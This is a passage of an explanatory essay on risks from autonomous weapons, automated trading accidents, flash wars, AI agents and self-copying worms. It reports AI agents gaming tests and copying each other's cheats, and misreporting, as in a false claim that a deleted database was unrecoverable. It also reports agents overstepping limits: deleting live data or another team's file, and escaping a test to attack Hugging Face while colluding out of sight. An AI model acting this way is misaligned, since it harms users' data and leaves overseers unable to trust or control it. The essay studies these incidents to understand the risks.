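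They also gave reasons for doubt. A government that expected to fight another major power might expand production quickly, and in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to handle "super swarms" of up to a million drones. The sales forecast is now badly out of date, because it was made before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where both armies have since used small attack drones in enormous numbers. A million deaths looks less far-fetched than when they wrote. But hundreds of millions of deaths would need hundreds of times as many drones, and increased production in one war does little to make that number more likely.

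An accidental catastrophe is less likely than a deliberate one. Somebody would first have to deliberately build millions of weapons and place them near cities around the world. The weapons would also have to mistake ordinary people for targets, and a drone that searches for radars or tanks would mostly ignore a crowd. Maas and colleagues thought that combining AI with nuclear weapons was considerably more dangerous. A swarm might contribute to a nuclear disaster by attacking the wrong country's forces in a crisis.

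### One fault across a whole fleet

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) studied the risk that an autonomous weapon attacks something its operators did not intend. His measure, "damage potential", is the damage a faulty weapon could do before a person could correct it. It depends on the weapon's power, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene.

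He compared two weapons that home in on radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so the same fault in its software has more time to find a wrong target. Suppose that each weapon passes one harmless radar every four and a half minutes, finds no real target, and mistakes 1 percent of harmless radars for enemy ones. The HARM has a 1 percent chance of attacking a harmless radar. The Harpy passes about 33 of them, and its chance is:

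1 − 0.99^33 ≈ 0.28

Each of these weapons can make only one wrong attack, because the attack destroys the weapon. A drone that carried several missiles and returned to base could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

In Scharre's account, the greatest danger is that the weapons are copies of one another. Soldiers make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. Identical weapons share their software faults, as the Patriot batteries shared their clock error, and an enemy who discovers such a fault can trigger it on purpose. Scharre wrote that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not revealed.

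Suppose an army releases autonomous weapons that each attack one target, and on average 1 percent of them attack the wrong one. The errors might be independent, so that each weapon has a 1 percent chance of a mistake. Or they might come from a shared fault, so that every weapon attacks the wrong target in 1 operation out of 100 and none does in the other 99.

| | 10 weapons | 100,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|
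| Average number of wrong attacks | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack, independent errors | 9.6% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack, shared fault | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that every attack is wrong, independent errors | 1 in 100 billion billion | Practically zero |
| Chance that every attack is wrong, shared fault | 1% | 1% |

An error rate of 1 percent usually produces no wrong attacks with 10 weapons, but about 1,000 with 100,000 weapons if the errors are independent. If a shared fault instead affects every weapon in 1 percent of operations, the average is the same, but each operation produces either no wrong attacks or 100,000. Operators might see dozens of operations without an error before the disaster and conclude that the weapon was safe.

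Releasing the weapons in stages would help. If the army sent 1,000 at a time and checked the results before sending more, a fault that affected every weapon from the start would cause 1,000 wrong attacks instead of 100,000. However, this gives up much of the advantage of a swarm, which is meant to overwhelm its target all at once. It also requires reliable reports from the battlefield, and commanders may want autonomous weapons because they can't communicate with weapons there.

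Even a few wrong attacks could still be disastrous during a tense standoff. Scharre pointed out that an army can't send a Harpy on patrol, because launching it is already a decision to attack, but could send a reusable armed drone to patrol a tense border. If the drone fired at a genuine enemy radar before war had begun, it might start the war even though its software had worked perfectly.

### The military case for autonomy

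The best argument for autonomous weapons is that they can keep working when radio links fail. An enemy can jam the signal between a drone and its operator, which makes the drone useless if it can't act on its own. Autonomous weapons can also respond faster than people, which matters most against a mass attack, and enter dangerous areas without risking a crew. A country that rejected them might lose to one that didn't, which is partly why the Defense Science Board has urged the American military to speed up its use of autonomy.

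They may also make fewer mistakes on average. Suppose that human operators attack the wrong target 2 percent of the time and autonomous weapons 1 percent of the time, but that the weapons also have a 0.5 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every attack wrong. In 100,000 attacks, the human operators make 2,000 mistakes. The average for the autonomous weapons is:

0.995 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 100,000 = 1,495

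The autonomous weapons do better on average, but their worst case is far worse. They would lose their average advantage if the chance of a shared fault rose above about 1 percent, and engineers would struggle to tell a 0.5 percent chance from a 1 percent chance in tests.

Scharre accepted that militaries could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in some places, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians. He recommended combining people and machines wherever possible. A drone could find a target by itself and send a picture to a person for approval, which needs only a weak radio link. Militaries would then need full autonomy only where no link worked. The military case for full autonomy is therefore strong when defending a ship against missiles or attacking radars far from any town, but much weaker when hunting people in a city.

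### Use and rules in late 2026

Weapons that can choose their own targets are already common. According to Maas and colleagues, a 2017 survey found 49 deployed systems that could attack targets without an operator's involvement. The first combat use of a drone swarm by any state was Israel's, in Gaza in May 2021, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*. A UN report that year suggested a Turkish-made drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya on its own. Such reports are hard to confirm, because a drone usually looks the same from the ground whether or not a person has approved the attack. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said in November 2026 that armies had used armed drones capable of independent strikes in a few conflicts, but such drones were not yet in widespread use.

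Reliability was at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models to run fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough for them. The department said it did not want weapons without human involvement either, but insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. (The two sides also disagreed about mass surveillance of Americans.)

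The kind of unreliability matters as well as the amount. The erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues measured in language models would be scattered across a fleet, like the independent errors in the table. Every weapon running the same model would share any consistent blind spot.

On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It is due to start work late in 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). A single command could test all the military's autonomous weapons to the same standard and quickly spread news of a fault. It might also encourage the services to buy the same software, which would make a fault more damaging.

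International rules are still some way off. On November 21, 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to draw up a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

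The experts' draft rules of December 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The draft also says states should restrict the area and duration of an operation, the types of target, and the number of attacks the weapons can make by themselves. Under the draft, people should be able to deactivate the weapons in time, or the weapons should be able to disable themselves. The GGE on LAWS had agreed on this wording only provisionally.

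A limit on the number of attacks is directly relevant to the scaling argument, but its effect depends on whether governments apply it to each weapon or to the whole operation. If each weapon may make only one attack, an army with 100,000 weapons can still make 100,000 attacks. A limit on the whole operation would cap the damage from a shared fault, as long as the limit did not depend on the same faulty software.

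## Automated systems that act faster than people can stop them

A limit on a weapon's attacks caps the damage even if nobody notices that the weapon has gone wrong. Most automated systems have no such limit, so the damage depends on how quickly people can stop them:

damage ≈ rate of harm × time to intervene

To stop an automated system that is causing harm, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out which system is responsible, and switch it off. Multiplying the time this takes by the rate of harm gives only a rough estimate of the total harm, because the rate can change in the meantime. The estimate is far too low for software that spreads by copying itself, for instance.

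### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, investigated the accident, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how old, unused code caused it.

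Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

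In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, those seven worked correctly, but the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server.

Power Peg handled only 212 customer orders that morning, but it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

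Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position had come from. The monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

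Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse. Those servers still had Power Peg, and new orders now activated it there too. If the orders were spread evenly across the servers, the harm could have accumulated up to eight times as fast.

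An automatic limit would have helped far more than quicker technicians. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 cents for each dollar of these positions. At that rate, it would have lost around $140,000 if the router had stopped automatically at $2 million, plus losses on orders already sent.

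The SEC thought a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Knight's disaster came from one faulty program. Two years earlier, a much larger part of the market had collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, though as far as anyone knows, the programs involved were mostly following their owners' instructions.

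The fullest official account is the final report that staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released on September 30, 2010, one of several documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The events went as follows:

1. Shares had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual.
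2. At 2:32 pm an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price. This time it took 20 minutes.
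3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them again, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster.
4. From 2:41 to 2:45:27, the E-mini fell by more than 5 percent. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
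5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned after the pause, and the price began to recover.
6. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading automatically because prices were moving so fast. With few real offers left, some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000 at which nobody expected to trade. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from their level a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.
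7. By 3:00 pm most shares were back at reasonable prices.

The third step is a feedback loop. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the firm's program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had appeared. The program used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which is usually a fair assumption but was wrong that afternoon.

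The causes are still in dispute. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarised the official view in its headline. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the firm accounted for less than 9 percent of E-mini trading while it was selling, and that it sold more than half of its contracts after the price began to recover. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, some 250 firms traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 pm, which leaves many others that could have caused the crash.

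High-frequency traders are the most commonly cited example of automated systems that act faster than people can stop them. An analyst in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* concluded from the official report that they were not responsible for the 2010 crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) later found that they had not triggered it but had made the price swings worse.

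American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His fake orders may have made the market more fragile, but he had switched off his main program about five minutes before the E-mini reached its lowest price, so he probably did not cause the crash alone.

At the lowest point of the crash, American shares had lost roughly a trillion dollars in value on paper, which popular accounts sometimes describe as money wiped out by simple algorithms. Most of the sudden loss disappeared within 20 minutes. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped nearly 1,000 points, finished the day down 348, and part of that decline came before the crash. The algorithms made the fall much faster and deeper than it would otherwise have been, but they weren't the only cause. People chose a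 selling program that ignored prices, on a day when investors already had good reason to sell, and other people decided to withdraw from the market.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically stops trading when prices move too far. This stops the harm, at least for a while, even if nobody understands the problem yet. The five-second pause in Chicago gave people very little time to think, but it stopped the feedback loop and let traders place new offers to buy.

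American exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the index had to fall by 10 percent to trigger them and it fell slightly less. In June 2010 the SEC and Finra, the brokerage industry's own regulator, began a trial of pauses for individual shares, and in September they tried out clearer rules for cancelling trades, according to WatersTechnology. The pauses lasted five minutes and applied to any share that moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Regulators banned stub quotes later that year. Since 2013, exchanges have blocked trades outside a band around each share's recent average price, and a fall of 7 percent now triggers the market-wide breakers. These breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

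Pauses can also do harm. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders value a fund using the prices of the shares in it, and many of those prices were missing or unreliable. Some traders may rush to sell as prices fall toward the level that triggers a pause, because they fear being unable to sell afterwards.

Circuit breakers that respond to prices can also miss faults that don't cause large price moves. At Knight, only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while the firm was making most of the trades in them, so a 10 percent limit would have done little to stop the trading in the rest, and Knight also needed a breaker on its own router.

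Stock trading is unusually easy to pause. Investors still own their shares after a five-minute halt, and exchanges can cancel mistaken trades. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its crew finds a faulty sensor, and shutting down a power station may black out a hospital. Engineers can build a useful circuit breaker only if the system has a safe state to stop in.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve in the cooling system stuck open and let water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also inferred from other instruments that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply that would have protected the reactor.

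In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that in some systems, several small faults will eventually combine into an accident. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

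Perrow also thought that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Operators need freedom to investigate when parts interact in strange ways. But if a fault can spread within seconds, they need to follow fixed orders immediately, and an organisation cannot easily train people to do both. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict or improve other risky technologies.

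The Knight accident fits Perrow's theory fairly well. The old code, the reused setting and the missed server would each have been harmless without the others, and the router was connected directly to the market. But if a second technician could have prevented the accident, as the SEC believed, it was hardly inevitable. Perrow could reply that the next accident would come from a combination of faults that the second technician had no reason to check.

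A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, was more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied what they called "high-reliability organisations", which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company. Carrier crews landed aircraft in quick succession on a moving ship. They trained constantly and checked each other's work, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Supervisors encouraged people to report their own mistakes.

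The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the optimists, since no weapon had ever exploded by accident, but he found many close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned this into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

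A good safety record can't easily decide between the theories. A system with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year has about a two in three chance of running for 20 years without one:

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The Berkeley group's findings are also less reassuring about very fast machines. A sailor has time to wave off an aircraft because its approach takes several seconds, but nobody could have examined Knight's trades one by one at 1,500 a second. Highly reliable staff would have had to act earlier, by testing the old code, reading the emails and building a router that could stop automatically.

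### Flash wars

Scharre and other military analysts have warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before either government can stop it. This could happen even if every weapon worked as designed, because the danger comes from how the two sides' rules interact. Each military keeps its rules secret, so no engineer has seen both sets.

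A harmless example occurred on Amazon in 2011. Two booksellers were offering *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on insect development. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, so as to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program charged about 1.2706 times the first one's price, perhaps because the seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. After both had responded, each price had been multiplied by:

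0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices as they rose until one copy cost more than $23 million. Reaching that price from $100 would take about 52 rounds. The programs changed their prices about once a day, so people had weeks to notice. At one round a second, the climb would have taken less than a minute.

Suppose two countries' weapons follow similar rules. Country A always answers an attack with 0.9 times the force it received, and country B answers with 1.3 times. Each round, with one response from each side, multiplies the force by 1.17, so after 20 rounds it is about 23 times its starting level, even though A was trying to calm things down. If each round takes 10 seconds, this happens in a little over three minutes. If B's factor were 1.05, each round would multiply the force by 0.945, and it would drop to about a third of its starting level after 20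 rounds. A therefore cannot tell whether its own rule is safe unless it knows B's.

The analogy with markets is imperfect because some features of war slow or limit escalation. Armies run out of weapons near the front, and missiles and aircraft take minutes or hours to arrive. Commanders also want to keep control, and they can program weapons to stop after a certain number of shots or require human approval for attacks on new kinds of target. There is no known case of a flash war. One seems most plausible where both sides have fast automated weapons close together, such as missile defences and drones in a disputed strait. A few minutes of fighting there could still push two governments into a larger war.

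A financial exchange can pause everyone's trading at once and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can pause two rival militaries at once or undo the sinking of a ship. A country that pauses its weapons alone may leave itself open to attack. Governments could agree on some limits in advance, such as keeping automated weapons out of certain areas, and set up a direct phone line between commanders. The line would be of little use in the first three minutes of a clash, though, unless the weapons were programmed to wait.

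### Agents with wide permissions

Even a slow AI agent can cause damage quickly, because a single command may delete a whole database and leave almost no time to intervene. The loss then depends mainly on the agent's permissions and on whether anyone has a usable backup.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent had permission to change the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his approval. According to the agent's explanation, it "panicked" when a query returned no results and ran a command that erased the data. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

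In an even simpler accident that month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI agent, which had permission to run commands on his computer, to move some files into a new folder. The agent's command to create the folder had apparently failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed. When Windows is told to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can instead give the file the folder's name. Each file the agent moved therefore replaced the one before it, until only the last was left. Checking the disk after trying to create the folder would have revealed the mistake.

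The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service that shows customers their cloud-computing costs. Engineers had let the agent change the system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than expected and that the same mistake could have happened with any tool. Both explanations can be true, since the agent's repair was drastic for a system that customers were using, and the permissions allowed it.

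It is hard to tell how common these accidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents reported by users, including 622 with destructive actions and 121 that caused severe harm. An AI model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. People also have little reason to report an agent that did its job, so the list can't be used to calculate an accident rate. A much smaller catalogue from the research organisation METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something or avoid detection, which is hard to describe as a simple misunderstanding.

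### Agents that cheat

Agents also cause trouble through reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of testing 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the reward hacking rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

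| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal described a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent had permission to delete the file, and the deletion did free up space.

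The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat that ordinary work may not, so the rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in practice. Even so, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a day with a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would have 80 cases of cheating a day.

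Testing models one at a time may miss how they behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so honest code would fail it. Agents could submit honest code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests.

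In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Each agent read the file and wrote its own code separately, without planning with the others.

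Even in the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 out of 68 agents cheated.

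Rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence, because it still showed other agents a working method. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. An early warning from an honest teammate was more effective. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the file did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82 percent cheated when the check had already accepted it.

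Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others were programmed to be honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds, or to about 57 of 191 on average. Where the honest agents gave warnings, the share was 12 percent. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Part of that gap may come from the problems, because agents and their neighbours would both cheat more on a problem that is easy to cheat on. The experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw are better evidence that cheating is contagious.

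The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and about four-fifths of the agents used the same model. Another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than a GPT model, so the ranking of companies may depend on the task.

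Something similar happened outside a controlled experiment in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents took a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work separately. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some escaped from the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) noted that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the test, that the network was less isolated than the testers had assumed, and that apparently nobody noticed for days. These agents planned and coordinated, so they were much more sophisticated than the thermostat-like systems at the simple end of the dumb-AI scenario. But they did serious damage in pursuit of a test score, and people were slow to intervene because nobody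 was watching.

### Groups in which nobody takes responsibility

A group can also fail when none of its members breaks a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

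Both goals could not be met. The test used records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27, at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 at $500 each:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and spending more, and teams tended to miss patients to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

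In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make a team safer or more dangerous. An operator could not have predicted the size of the gap from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because other people are present. Each programmer in a team had one part of the software to write. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished product on real data, and so less likely to discover that it would miss patients. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was more likely than an agent working alone to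 ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the estimated gap on the sepsis task shrank by 84 percent. The same explanation worked less well for the news task. An AI model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts, so some of its judgements may be wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows why a larger team can be worse at catching mistakes. Suppose that a single agent has a 90 percent chance of testing the finished software. In a team of nine, each agent assumes that testing is somebody else's job and has only a 5 percent chance of doing it. The chance that nobody tests it is:

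0.95^9 ≈ 0.63

The team skips the test 63 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the single agent. Adding agents eventually helps if each agent's chance of checking stays the same, but not if each new agent makes the others less likely to check.

Neither asking agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the software. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. The remedy may not work as well elsewhere, because the study used only Claude models older than Anthropic's best of late 2026 and the goals were deliberately set in conflict. It also gives one agent wider permissions than the rest, which helps only if that agent's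 judgement is sound.

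## Programs and machines that copy themselves

A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. It takes the animal's cells apart for material to copy itself, and the animal dies as a side effect. Critch and Krueger pointed out that the virus has to succeed at only one narrow task, getting past the immune system. They listed fast copying among the abilities that could make an AI system prepotent (able to transform the Earth in a way that people cannot stop).

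Copying also lets a system gain power that nobody gave it. A Patriot battery can fire only the missiles that people have loaded, and Knight's router could trade only through Knight's accounts. But a program that copies itself gains the use of every computer it reaches, and it spreads without any strategy, like the nuclear contamination in Carlsmith's comparison.

### Exponential and logistic growth

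If every copy makes new copies at a steady rate and nothing gets in the way, the number of copies doubles in a fixed time, d. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after time t is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Delay increases the harm much more here than with a system that does harm at a constant rate. If a program doubles every 8.5 seconds, waiting one minute multiplies the number of copies by about 133. If it doubles every 37 minutes, the same delay adds only 2 percent.

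Exponential growth has to end, because the program runs out of computers to infect. Suppose that K computers are vulnerable and that each copy looks for them at random. As more of them become infected, more of the attempts are wasted:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate at the start, equal to ln 2 / d. When 1 percent of the vulnerable computers are infected, each copy still spreads at 99 percent of its original rate, but when 90 percent are infected, it spreads at a tenth of that rate. The solution is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at K:

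N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer began to spread through a fault in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph of text. It sent copies of itself to random internet addresses as fast as each infected machine's connection allowed.

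*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. An early copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and about one in 57,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses led to a vulnerable machine. Each copy would find a new machine to infect about every 14 seconds on average, so the total would double about every 10 seconds.

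Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. If nothing had slowed it, one infected machine would have become 75,000 after about 16 doublings:

8.5 × log₂(75,000) ≈ 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes

The real worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. A shortage of new victims explains little of the difference, because the logistic curve allows for that shortage and still reaches 90 percent after only 2.7 minutes. Slammer spread more slowly mainly because it clogged the networks it was using. At their early speed, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million addresses a second. The actual total levelled off at about 55 million a second after three minutes, because the copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because ten minutes is an upper limit and the researchers could not tell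 exactly when most of the machines became infected.

Slammer's traffic overloaded networks, although the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) describes two programming mistakes that meant each copy could reach only some of the internet's addresses. Different copies could reach different addresses, so the worm still spread almost everywhere.

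Microsoft had released a fix months before the Slammer outbreak, but many owners had not installed it. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. The blocking caused unusually little disruption, since Slammer used a channel that carried little important traffic. If the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself.

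Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. They were right about the speed required, but an automatic filter that mistook ordinary traffic for a worm could cut off a hospital or a bank.

### The Morris worm

The Morris worm of 1988 did damage that its author had tried to avoid. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak computer security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, he designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. He meant it to use little computing time and to avoid accumulating copies on any one machine.

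The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris realised that programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He also expected people to shut down each computer every week or two, which would remove any copies that had built up.

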